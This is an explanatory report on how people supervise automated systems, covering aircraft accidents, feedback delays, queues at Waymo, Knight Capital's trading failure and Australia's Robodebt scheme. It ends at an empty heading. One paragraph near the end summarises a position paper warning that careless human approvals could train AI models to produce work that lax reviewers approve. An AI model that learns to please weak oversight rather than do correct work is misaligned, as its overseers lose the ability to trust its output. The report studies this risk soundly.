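The last row covers drivers who see the obstacle and know the computer has not reacted. They need to know that they can brake and how long to wait before braking, so a better warning about the obstacle would not help them. The method also separates drivers who falsely believe the path is clear from those who know they are unsure, because an unsure driver may check.

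Green and colleagues compared four versions of the system. The simplest only steered, and the most advanced also braked, accelerated, changed gear and watched for obstacles. As the computer took over more work, the number of unsafe actions it could take rose from 5 to 28. The driver's number fell from 42 to 41 and then 38, but rose to 44 in the most advanced version. These counts suggest that a manufacturer cannot assume the driver's part becomes simpler as the computer's grows. They do not show that the advanced version is more dangerous, because they measure how many errors are possible, not how often drivers would make them.

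Analysts can also use the procedure to trace a single fatal decision. In 2013, Asiana flight 214 approached San Francisco too low and too slowly, and struck a sea wall. The pilot had raised the nose while the engines were idling, which slowed the aircraft further. According to Thomas (2018), in *A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions*, he did this because he believed the autothrottle, which controls engine power, would "wake up" and add thrust. It would have if both flight directors had been off. The pilot had called for both to be off and assumed that his colleague had switched off the other one. Thomas (2020) points out that nothing in the cockpit showed him whether his colleague had done so. The Bangalore pilot had made the same assumption about his colleague 23 years earlier, in an aircraft from a different manufacturer.

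The three questions overlap. Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten (2021), in *Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations*, used them to study lorry drivers at a Dutch port who ignored signs diverting them from closed terminals. They found 92 unsafe control actions and more than 400 scenarios that could lead to them, and proposed 29 countermeasures. An answer to one question often answered the others, because people's beliefs affect their choices, which affect what they learn. For example, a driver may go to a closed terminal to get feedback on whether it is really closed, which an analyst would miss by treating the trip only as disobedience.

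### Why a wrong action can seem reasonable

In 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic when ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the sea. He kept pulling back for much of the fall, although he needed to lower the nose. *Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017) uses this accident to show how the authors' extension explains such behaviour.

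According to Human Factors 101's *Air France Flight 447*, the crew expected bad weather and took the shaking of the aircraft for turbulence. They also believed that the aircraft's protections would prevent a stall. That was true in normal flight, but some of the protections had switched off when the speed readings failed. The stall warning was also confusing because it stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computer to treat as valid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the speed rose and the warning returned, so lowering the nose seemed to cause it.

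Leveson argues that people in such situations must form a provisional explanation from incomplete and contradictory signals. They may hold on to it too long and look mainly for evidence that supports it, or they may switch explanations with each new alarm and never form a coherent picture. It is clear only in hindsight which mistake they were closer to making. Procedures do not remove the problem, because an investigator can blame operators for departing from a rule that was right or for following one that was wrong.

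This reasoning could excuse almost anything, since any action looks sensible given some belief. A useful check is whether other competent people with the same information would have done the same. In the A320 simulator study, experienced pilots had the same gap in their knowledge, which points to the design or the training. It is less clear that other competent operators would have watched a television show, as the Tempe operator did. Air France 447 is somewhere in between, because the stall warning also sounded for long periods when it was correct, and the crew never acknowledged it.

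### Bainbridge's ironies

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. Engineers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. They also leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are often the hardest tasks, and the people doing them no longer get the practice or continuous feedback that came with doing the easy ones.

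The Air France crew suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable instruments. According to *Flying*, the French investigators found that airline crews received very little simulator training in this and none in recovering from a high-altitude stall. *Lessons from the Air France 447 Disaster* (Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik, 2017) connects the accident to the way cockpit automation limits pilots' experience. Skills can also fade over a career, and even a well-practised pilot has to work out the aircraft's speed, altitude and mode before taking over.

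Bainbridge's argument also applies when nothing urgent is happening. If a computer makes decisions faster or with more data than a person can, the person cannot check each decision by working it out again. Supervisors then judge whether decisions look acceptable, which is a weaker test than whether they are correct. Leveson cites research finding that air traffic controllers understood the traffic less well at the high volumes computers had made possible.

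This weakens a common argument for keeping a person in the loop, that the person will step in when the computer cannot handle a situation. It does not show that automation makes systems less safe overall, because a computer may prevent more accidents than its supervisor's lack of practice causes.

### What a caseworker can learn from a score

Decision software creates the same problems in an office. Suppose the caseworker reviewing the cleaner's benefits sees only a risk score of 87 out of 100. The score doesn't show which records the software used, how old they are or which rule made them look suspicious. Another household might have the same score because someone really had failed to report a new job. Leveson describes a similar fault in a medical device that used two alarm messages for four conditions. The meaning of a message depended on the device's mode, which the device did not display,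 so staff had to guess what had gone wrong.

An explanation can improve the caseworker's model of the automation, but its wording matters. "Income doubled in May" is accurate, yet it suggests a new job. "Two four-weekly wage payments arrived in May" would let the caseworker recognise the payday problem and realise that the software was probably misjudging other households too.

Neither explanation adds new information about the household, because both come from the same payroll record as the score. If the employer had reported the wrong wage, the score and the explanation would still agree, and both would be wrong. The caseworker can check whether the software's reasoning is consistent, but needs a payslip or a telephone call to check its facts.

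The screen shows even less about what happens after a decision. A family that wrongly loses its payment and does not appeal looks the same as one that was not entitled to it. The caseworker may take the lack of complaints as a sign that the software is working, as the air traffic controller took silence to mean that the aircraft had changed frequency. The software also gives no signal about households it failed to flag.

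Even a caseworker with access to other evidence may not look for it. Reviewers tend to accept automated outputs without enough checking, and a high score gives them a provisional explanation before they open the file. Leveson recommends that decision aids offer help only when the user asks for it, so that people keep practising their own judgement. That advice is hard to follow in an office that bought the software to score every household every night. The caseworker could at least read the file and form a view before seeing the score, although this would take some of the time the office hoped to save.

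## What do delays do to a supervisor's control?

Every control loop takes time to carry out commands and return information, and Leveson warns that accidents can follow when designers do not allow for that time. Harm can build up before anyone stops it. A caseworker can check a payslip and reach the right answer, but still fail the household if the rent fell due the week before. Less obviously, a sensible controller working from old information can keep correcting a problem that has already gone, and so create the opposite problem.

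### Where the time goes

In *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, Brehmer and Elg distinguish three delays between a decision and news of its result: dead time, the time constant and the information delay (called feedback delay in this report). The time the supervisor takes adds to these delays.

| Delay | Meaning | In the benefits office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dead time | From the decision until the process starts to respond | The caseworker restores a payment on Tuesday, but the payment system runs on Friday |
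| Time constant | How long the process takes to respond once it has started | The family needs two months to catch up on its rent |
| Feedback delay | From a change in the process until the controller learns of it | Managers hear of a wrongful stop only when an appeal succeeds |
| Supervisor's own time | Noticing, deciding and acting | The file waits nine days, and the check takes twenty minutes |

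Engineers use "time constant" more narrowly, for the time in which a simple process completes about 63 per cent of its response.

A caseworker who restores a payment and hears nothing for a week cannot tell which delay is responsible. The payment system may not have run, or the family may have the money but nobody has reported it. These delays call for different responses. According to Leveson, a controller facing dead time or a long time constant has to predict when an action will be needed and start early, while one facing feedback delay has to predict when an earlier action has taken effect, so as not to repeat it.

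Designers sometimes add delay on purpose. Uber's one-second pause before braking in Tempe was dead time that its engineers added to filter out false alarms. Other delays are unintended results of office routine. Leveson mentions an aircraft that took off from the wrong runway at Lexington Airport. The company that supplied the crew's charts had received notice of temporary changes to the taxiways, but its software reported only information that arrived during business hours from Monday to Friday, so the charts did not match the airport.

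### Why late corrections overshoot

Suppose the benefits office stops 100 more payments a month than it should. Its managers can correct this by adjusting the score at which the software recommends a stop. They are cautious, so each month they adjust it enough to correct half of the last error they observed. If their data is current, the error falls from 100 to 50, then to 25, and soon becomes negligible.

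Now suppose the figures are four months old, and the error had been steady at 100 for some time before the managers began.

| Month | Error with current data | Error with data four months old |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | -100 |
| 6 | 2 | -175 |
| 9 | 0 | -100 |
| 11 | 0 | 63 |
| 15 | 0 | 288 |

In month 2 the office is stopping the right number of payments, but the managers' report still shows 100 too many, so they keep correcting. By month 6 the office is stopping 175 too few, and so is paying people who are not entitled to the money. The managers start to see this in month 7 and reverse course, but again they correct for too long. In month 15 the office stops 288 payments too many, almost three times the original error, even though each monthly decision was reasonable given the figures the managers had.

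A standard equation describes the same behaviour when correction is continuous:

x'(t) = -k x(t - d)

Here x is the error, x' is the rate at which it changes, k is the fraction of the observed error that the controller removes per unit of time, and d is the delay. The error shrinks to zero only if k times d is less than π/2, or about 1.57. In the office, k is 0.5 per month and d is four months, so k times d is 2 and the error does not shrink to zero.

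At the limit, the error swings forever without growing or shrinking. Let x(t) = cos(wt), where w sets the speed of the swing. Its rate of change is -w sin(wt). The equation requires this to equal -k cos(wt - wd), and the two match if wd = π/2 and k = w, so kd = π/2. The delay is then a quarter of a full swing. The controller receives the peak reading when the true error is zero, so it pushes hardest when no push is needed. That push carries the error to an equal peak on the other side. With a longer delay or a stronger correction, each peak is higher than the last.

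k times d measures how much correction a controller orders before seeing the first result. A controller can therefore react strongly to fresh information but only gently to old information. People are often tempted to react strongly to old information by giving a firmer instruction when the first seems to have had no effect.

Because the managers act in monthly steps, the exact limit for them is a little tighter than the equation gives. With data four months old, they must remove less than about 35 per cent of the observed error each month for the swings to die away. To avoid overshooting at all, they must remove no more than about 8 per cent, but the error then takes seven months to fall by half, whereas it took one month with current data.

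The equation simplifies by assuming a fixed delay, a controller who always responds in the same proportion to the error, and an error that stays constant when nobody acts. Some processes settle by themselves, as a hot drink cools, and can tolerate more delay, while others get worse as the controller waits.

### How people handle delayed systems

In the beer game, a classroom simulation from MIT, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each fills orders from the player below and orders more beer from the player above, and the beer takes at least three weeks to arrive. Keeping a case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and owing a customer a case costs a dollar. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) analysed 11 games with 44 players, including students and senior executives. Customers ordered four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after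 that.

This single step was the only outside disturbance. The players turned it into a cycle lasting 21 weeks on average. Factory orders rose from 4 cases a week to an average peak of 32, an increase seven times as large as the change in customer demand. Stocks ran out and then piled up. On average, the teams' costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule that Sterman had tuned by computer. The rule used only information that the players also had.

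He then estimated how each player had decided what to order. The players' main fault was reacting to the beer they lacked while largely ignoring the beer already on its way. On average they took account of about a third of it, and only five of the 44 took account of more than two-thirds. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another meal each time the waiter passes, because the first has not arrived.

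Two factory players faced the same delay, but one amplified the rise in the distributor's orders and the other dampened it, so delay alone did not cause the swings. The first player ignored all the beer in production and ordered about two-thirds of the shortage every week for three weeks before any of it arrived. The distributor's orders had risen from 4 to 20, and this player's own orders rose from 4 to 50. The second player faced a distributor whose orders reached 50, but counted everything already in production and corrected about a third of the remaining gap each week. That factory's orders rose by less than the distributor's had.

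After the game, most players blamed the customers. Asked to sketch customer demand, they drew it rising steeply and then collapsing, and some refused to believe that it had been almost flat. A supervisor who makes this mistake will ask for better forecasts when the corrections are the problem. Practice may not prevent the mistake. In another experiment, reported in *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, people who repeatedly managed a simulated new product still did poorly compared with what was possible, especially when the feedback was complex.

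The beer game leaves out much of a real manager's job, and its players worked under time pressure and could not consult one another. Sterman finds it implausible that a real manager would forget goods on order. He thinks the more likely problem in an economy is that firms do not know what their competitors have ordered. A similar problem could arise within the benefits office. If a team manager tells caseworkers to approve fewer stops while head office raises the software's threshold, each may be correcting the whole error without knowing about the other's correction.

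The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer studied delay with simulated forest fires. The player sees a map, receives reports of a fire and sends out fire-fighting units. The fire spreads while they travel, so the player has to send enough units for the fire they will find on arrival. Brehmer and Nählinder summarise the earlier results in *Achieving what cannot be done*. Players coped with travel time by sending many units quickly, but had considerable trouble when units were slow to start or reported late. This may be because players can watch units travelling across the map but have to infer the other delays.

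Even when people compensated for travel time, they did so crudely. Brehmer and Nählinder gave ten students nearby fires that needed one unit and distant fires that needed four. The students sent an average of 3.2 units to the nearby fires and 4.2 to the distant ones. They had also moved almost all their units into new positions before any fire began. In a second experiment, with 40 students, those who could not move their units beforehand failed to distinguish between the two kinds of fire. Brehmer and Elg gave 46 students 60 practice fires and showed them the correct answer after each mistake. The students did not measurably improve, and they kept sending more units than needed, a habit the researchers call "better safe than sorry".

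That rule works well when extra units cost little, but less well when the response can itself do harm, as suspending the scoring tool can.

### The time it takes to take over

A person who takes over from an automated controller has to notice that something is wrong, look, understand and act, and then the machine has to respond. The Tempe operator moved the steering wheel roughly a second after looking up, and the car travelled nearly 20 metres in that time.

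Steering is also only the start of a recovery. At 45 mph, a car travels about 20 metres each second. If its driver takes three seconds to respond and then brakes hard, at about 7 metres per second squared, the car needs almost 90 metres to stop. If the driver takes eight seconds, it needs about 190. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, but two Lion Air crews took eight. A designer who plans for the average response time won't allow enough time for slower drivers, who are the most likely to need it.

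Even skilled human backups need time to "get their bearings", as Leveson puts it, and hurrying them does not help if they then act on an outdated picture of the process. The designers of the aircraft collision-avoidance device had to allow for both the pilot's response time and the time the aircraft takes to change course.

A promise that a person can take over means little unless we know how long the person needs, including in slow cases, and how long the process allows. An alert at the last moment technically satisfies the promise, even if the person has too little time to act, and the person may also be blamed for the outcome.

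### A queue is a delay

A reviewer who takes half a minute over each request can clear two a minute. If 1.9 arrive each minute, just under that limit, the average request will take ten minutes from arrival to answer, including nine and a half minutes of waiting.

Requests do not arrive evenly, so a queue forms when several come together. When none come, the reviewer sits idle and cannot work ahead. The less spare capacity the reviewer has, the longer each queue lasts and the more likely another cluster is to arrive before the queue clears. If arrivals and review times both vary at random in the way the simplest queueing model assumes, the average time from a request's arrival to its clearance is 1/(c - a) minutes, where c is the number of requests the reviewer can clear per minute and a is the number that arrive per minute.

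| Requests per minute | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time from request to answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 1.5 | 75% | 2 minutes |
| 1.9 | 95% | 10 minutes |
| 1.98 | 99% | 50 minutes |
| More than 2 | 100% | Grows without limit |

When reviewers are busy 95 per cent of the time, a household or vehicle waits nineteen times as long as the review takes, though a manager may think the office efficient. Reviewers can shorten the queue by spending less time on each request, but they then do less of the checking that the office employed them to do.

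Sharing a queue helps with ordinary variation. If two such reviewers share a queue that receives 3.8 requests a minute, the average time falls from ten minutes to about five, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. Sharing does not help when something makes everyone ask at once. Suppose a single reviewer receives three requests a minute for an hour. By the end, about 60 are waiting, and the newest will wait half an hour. If arrivals then drop back to 1.5 a minute, clearing the backlog takes about two more hours, because it shrinks by only one request every two minutes.

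### The San Francisco blackout

In December 2025 a power failure blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, including many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that this is safe. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but the blackout caused a sudden rise in requests. A backlog formed, some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

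Waymo's account gives no figures for the requests, the staff or the waiting times, so outsiders cannot calculate how overloaded the reviewers were, but the pattern matches what the arithmetic predicts. On a normal day, cars run into trouble largely independently, and a small staff can serve a large fleet. In a blackout, many cars send the same request within minutes of each other. Waymo says that it introduced the confirmations out of caution when its service was young and that they had worked in smaller power failures, but the fleet had since grown too large for them.

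Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, offered several guesses before Waymo explained what had happened. One was that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Photographs showed some of the taxis blocking others. In such a jam, answering requests in the order they arrive may achieve nothing, because a car later in the queue for help may be blocking the first one. Smith also suggested that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received. Waymo's explanation supports the guess about overload, but Waymo did not say how it ordered the requests.

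The blackout also shows that approval is not always the safest form of supervision, because its safety depends on what the process does while waiting for a person to agree. A household keeps its payment while the software's recommendation waits for a caseworker, but a car that waits at a junction blocks other cars, and perhaps a fire engine.

Waymo responded by sending its cars more information about power failures so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". That should reduce the queue, but it also removes some human checks in unusual conditions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the reviewers had stopped a car from making a mistake. If they almost always approved the car's choice, the confirmations added delay and very little safety. If they often rejected it, the company needed more reviewers or a better place for the cars to wait.

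### A loop faster than its supervisors

Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its software made 4 million unwanted trades in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened.

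Knight had written new code for the program that sent its orders to the market. A technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers, and nobody checked. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched this function on. The function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's request, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades and had not tested the function afterwards. When 212 customer orders reached the server, it kept sending orders to the market without stopping. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders had been filled, but that information never reached the program sending orders to the market.

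Knight had feedback before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error in the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Senior staff noticed large holdings building up when the market opened. But their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and did not display each account's limits. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate. The unwanted shares went into an account that held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they had come from. The program kept trading while staff looked for the fault. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers as well and made the problem worse.

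The program traded too fast for better vigilance to have been enough. It averaged almost 1,500 trades a second and built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares bought and shares sold without owning them. That is roughly $2.5 million for each second of the episode. The account had a limit of $2 million, which the program would have passed within a second at the average rate, before anyone could have read a warning. Even if someone had noticed at once and stopped the program in five minutes, the firm would still have had some $740 million in unwanted positions.

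Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The firm also had no procedures for when staff should disconnect a faulty system. The SEC notes that one trading group did have automatic shutdowns for certain strategies, so the idea was familiar inside the company. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets.

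Knight's supervisors had an important job before the market opened, when someone could have set the limit, connected it to the trading program and checked the eighth server. After the open, all people could do was shut the system down, and no one had decided who should do that or on what evidence.

### Ways to buy time

The most direct remedy is to shorten the delay. Knight could have made its warnings visible, and the benefits office could pay restored claims daily instead of weekly. Leveson describes ways to design around the delays that remain, though each has a drawback.

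One response to delay is to delegate control to a lower level that gets its information sooner. An automatic limit can stop a trading program before a manager sees any figures, and a caseworker who can restore a payment without a manager's signature may do so in time for a family to pay its rent. But the lower level sees less of the whole system. Information from one account may not show whether a large position is an error or half of a sensible trade. Delegation also adds controllers that may give conflicting instructions, as an air traffic controller and a collision-avoidance device did over Germany in 2002. The higher level keeps the slower task of checking whether the limits are still right.

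Prediction lets a controller base an action on the state the process will be in when the action takes effect. The beer-game player who counted the beer already in production was predicting. The benefits office managers could do the same by keeping a list of the changes they have made whose results have not yet appeared in their figures. In month 2 they would see that the corrections already under way were enough, and stop making more. Their predictions would be only as good as their process model. If they overestimate the effect of a new threshold, they will stop too soon and not find out for four months.

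Feedforward control responds to a disturbance before it causes an error. The office can tell from the calendar which months will contain two four-weekly paydays, so it can correct the income rule for those months without waiting for a family to complain. Waymo's decision to send its cars information about power failures is similar, since a car can then receive the information before it reaches the dark traffic lights. Feedforward works only if somebody has foreseen the disturbance and worked out the right response. It can also make matters worse if the information is wrong, so it supplements feedback rather than replacing it.

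When none of these is fast enough, the automated controller can move the process into a safe state and let the supervisor investigate without time pressure. This works only if such a state exists. A trading program can stop sending orders, although the firm keeps the shares it has already bought. A car can pull over if there is somewhere to do so. An aircraft in flight cannot stop. Smith argues that the industry's definition of a "minimal risk condition", the state an automated car should reach when it cannot continue, needs a minimum standard. In his view, a system that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably should not count as able to manage without a driver's help.

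For a household already receiving benefits, the safe state is usually to keep paying until a person has checked the case, although the office may lose some money it cannot recover. Doing nothing would leave a new applicant without income, so the office would need a different default, such as a provisional payment after a fixed number of days.

An automatic safe state also needs a trigger, and false triggers cause problems. If Knight's program had halted whenever trading was unusually busy, customers would have been unable to trade on the days when they most wanted to. Leveson recommends that commands that reduce a hazard be easy to issue, with several ways to trigger them, and that commands that increase it be hard to issue, requiring more than one input. She also wants a margin between the conditions for entering and leaving a protective mode, so that the system does not switch back and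 forth. The supervisor must also be told about the change, because some automation handles faults so smoothly that people learn of the trouble only when they have to take over.

A delayed command can also take effect after the reason for it has gone. During a test of a B-1A bomber, an engineer in the cockpit ordered the weapons bay door to close while a mechanic was working on it. The mechanic had blocked the door, so it didn't move, but the command remained active. Several hours later, when the maintenance was complete, someone removed the block, and the door closed and killed a worker. Leveson recommends giving every input and command an expiry time. A benefits office could apply this to approvals. If a caseworker approves stopping a household's benefits in May and the payment system isn't ready to carry out the decision until July, the software should require a new approval first, because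 the household's income may have changed since May.

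## How does a supervised system become less safe over time?

A system that was safe when an office approved it can become dangerous without anyone deciding that it should. The supplier updates the software, experienced staff leave, and people who once checked every file find quicker ways to work.

The levels above the supervisor are supposed to notice when the system becomes less safe. They can use complaints, appeals, audits and court rulings to check whether the organisation's decisions are right. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government carried on with the scheme for years despite warnings through nearly all of these channels.

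### When one part changes and the others do not

Asynchronous evolution occurs when one part of a system changes without the necessary changes in other parts. The term comes from the French psychologist Jacques Leplat. *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) gives the example of the European rocket Ariane 5, which reused Ariane 4's navigation software but flew a different trajectory. On the first flight, in 1996, the software computed a value too large for it to store, and the rocket broke up within a minute of launch.

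A product can become less safe without changing if people use it in new ways. Engineers who analysed the hazards of early pacemakers assumed an adult patient, lying quietly while a doctor adjusted the device. Doctors later implanted pacemakers in children, so the analysis no longer held. Boeing made a similar mistake with the 737 MAX. According to Kroll and colleagues, it told regulators that MCAS had already worked well in a military tanker, although the airliner's version had key differences.

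A supervised system can become less safe when its supervisors aren't told about changes to it. Ground controllers lost contact with the SOHO solar observatory in 1998 partly because nobody had told them about a change to a procedure for its gyroscopes.

Suppose the benefits office's caseworkers have learned to check every recommendation that involves four-weekly wages. The supplier then releases a new version of the software that handles those wages properly but also uses an often outdated register of self-employed income. Nobody changes the caseworkers' training.

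| Per 1,000 recommendations | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong because of four-weekly wages | 16 | 1 |
| Errors the caseworkers catch | 16 | 1 |
| Families who wrongly lose their payment | 4 | 9 |

The software makes half as many mistakes, yet more than twice as many families lose their money. A test of the software alone would show only the improvement. To prevent these losses, the supplier has to know what the caseworkers rely on, and the caseworkers have to hear about the new weakness before the new version goes live.

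### Drift

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, pictured people at work as moving around in a space with three boundaries. The organisation runs out of money beyond the first, staff have more work than they can manage beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third. Managers try to save money and staff try to reduce their workload, and both efforts tend to move work towards the third boundary. People notice quickly when they overspend or are overworked, but they may not find the limit of safe operation until they have crossed it.

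In the benefits office, caseworkers might begin by calling every household before they approve stopping its payments. When files pile up, they call only families with children, and later only those whose file looks odd. Each shortcut saves hours and seems to do no harm, because most families who wrongly lose their payments don't appeal. New caseworkers learn the latest shortcut as the normal procedure.

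Rasmussen argued that major accidents often come from this kind of migration rather than from coinciding independent failures. Leveson applies the idea to the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed at least 2,000 people. The company and the Indian government blamed the improper cleaning of a pipe. She thinks the maintenance worker played only a minor part, because the plant's defences had been weakening for years and some other error would have caused a disaster.

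After an accident, almost any organisation's history can look like a slide towards it, so the idea of drift is more useful if someone measures drift beforehand. For example, the office could track the share of stops that caseworkers approve without a telephone call. Leveson, following Rasmussen, prefers making the limits of safe work visible and reducing the pressure on staff to punishing every departure from procedure.

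### Supervisors who lose their skill

The supervisor's own ability can also decline. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in a Lancet journal in 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Once the software was in place, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

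Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent afterwards (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Critics pointed out that the centres carried out many more colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with the software, and tired or hurried doctors may find less. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to the software pointing things out, a habit that could be reversed faster than a real loss of skill. Either the habit or the loss of skill would matter on a day when the software was switched off.

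*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues more broadly that overseeing AI wears down the abilities it depends on. The paper cites research in which experienced programmers took an AI agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Beginners may be worse off, because they may never acquire the skills that oversight needs. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers train many models on people's judgements of their output, so careless approvals could teach later models to produce work that careless reviewers approve. This is a position paper arguing for design changes, and it is better evidence that the problem is plausible than of how large it is.

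### How an organisation learns that it is wrong

No single channel shows an organisation all of its mistakes.

| Channel | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints | Trouble, often early | People who cannot get through or do not know that a decision was wrong |
| Appeals | Whether one decision was right | Everyone who does not appeal |
| Audits | How common errors are, including uncontested ones | Whatever the organisation keeps from the auditor |
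| Court rulings | Whether the rule itself is lawful | Cases that the organisation settles first |

Suppose the benefits office stops 20,000 payments in a year and 1,000 of those stops are wrong. Fifty of the affected families appeal and 45 win. A manager who counts successful appeals will put the error rate at about 0.2 per cent, when it is 5 per cent. An auditor who rechecked 200 stops chosen at random would expect to find ten mistakes, which should be enough to show the manager that the estimate is far too low.

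Organisations also lose feedback by punishing the people who provide it. Marais and Leveson report in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety* that when the US aviation regulator gave pilots immunity for reporting near-collisions, the number of reports tripled. When it withdrew the immunity, reports fell to about a sixth, presumably because pilots were less willing to report near-collisions rather than because fewer occurred.

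Other feedback arrives but has no effect beyond the case that produced it. If the office repays each family that wins an appeal and changes nothing else, it satisfies the families most able to challenge it and removes much of the pressure to correct the income rule. Marais and Leveson call this fixing symptoms rather than root causes.

A court can judge the whole system at once. In 2020, a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a Dutch government system that built risk profiles to detect benefit and tax fraud. Dobbe recounts that the court found the legislation did not say what facts could justify treating someone as a higher risk.

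### How Robodebt worked

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits, began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. A Royal Commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on it in 2023. The blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview, which explains the scheme's method.

Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight from July to December, then lost the job and lived on benefits until June, correctly reporting no income. The tax office's records showed $13,000 for the financial year. If the employer had given the whole year as the period of work, the software divided the $13,000 by 26 and treated the student as having earned $500 in every fortnight, including the 13 without work. It then calculated an overpayment for those 13 fortnights and could add a 10 per cent penalty. The law based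 benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that people got help when they needed it.

The government had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but a mismatch only prompted a compliance officer to look into the case. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required details from the employer. Under Robodebt, the department sent 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to prove the software wrong, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, even though its website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

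The department wanted as little staff involvement as possible, and deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters. If a recipient did not answer, the software averaged their income and the debt stood. The safeguard therefore depended on replies from people who might have moved house or stopped checking their government account years before. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those subject to the online system.

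### What officials knew

The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits law and policy. The overview and a summary of the Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet show how often officials received evidence against averaging.

| Date | Evidence | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers doubted that averaging fitted the law, and just over 95 per cent of averaged debts in an internal analysis differed from those worked out by hand | The proposal went to Cabinet without mentioning averaging |
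| Mid-2015 | About 60 per cent of people in a pilot did not respond | A written brief for the head of Human Services went no further |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Press reports and complaints described wrong debts | Ministers adjusted the process and kept averaging |
| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt | Human Services neither appealed nor stopped |
| Mid-2017 | Consultants had almost finished a critical report | Human Services never took delivery of it |
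| August 2018 | Outside solicitors advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible | Social Services never had the advice finalised |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General gave similar advice | Eight weeks later, the government stopped raising debts on averaging alone |

Averaging therefore continued for about two years and eight months after the March 2017 ruling. Australian officials had current information but made no correction, unlike the benefits office managers in the earlier delay calculation, who overcorrected because their figures were old.

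Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that set up the Commission, told parliament that it had found 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected averaging (Department of Social Services, *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). Human Services followed the tribunal's order in each case but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level. According to The Canberra Times, an appeal to the next level would have made the cases public, but the departments did not appeal.

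According to The New Daily (2023), the manager of the appeals branch told the Commission that 400 staff could not read all of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year. That is a reasonable objection to reading every decision, but a tally of the reasons for each defeat would have revealed the pattern. The department had something close to such a tally in April and May 2017, when the same manager sent its chief lawyer summaries of tribunal cases about the scheme. The second set included the March ruling. Although the department had collected the information in one place, nobody with the power to stop the scheme acted on it.

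The departments also treated the worst harm case by case. By July 2017, the responsible minister knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families saw the scheme as a factor. The departments may have reviewed individual deaths internally, but no death led them to examine the scheme as a whole.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, might have ended the scheme in 2017. Social Services officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice from him, then gave it to him with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. In April he reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. This was worse than having no report, because an organisation that knows it has not been audited may still ask for an audit.

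Restoring a human check did not solve the problem either, because staff who correctly follow an unlawful rule still produce unlawful debts. In 2017, the minister had a manual step added before the software averaged anyone's income. Over the next three financial years, averaging still contributed to between 52 and 66 per cent of the scheme's debts.

### Was it drift?

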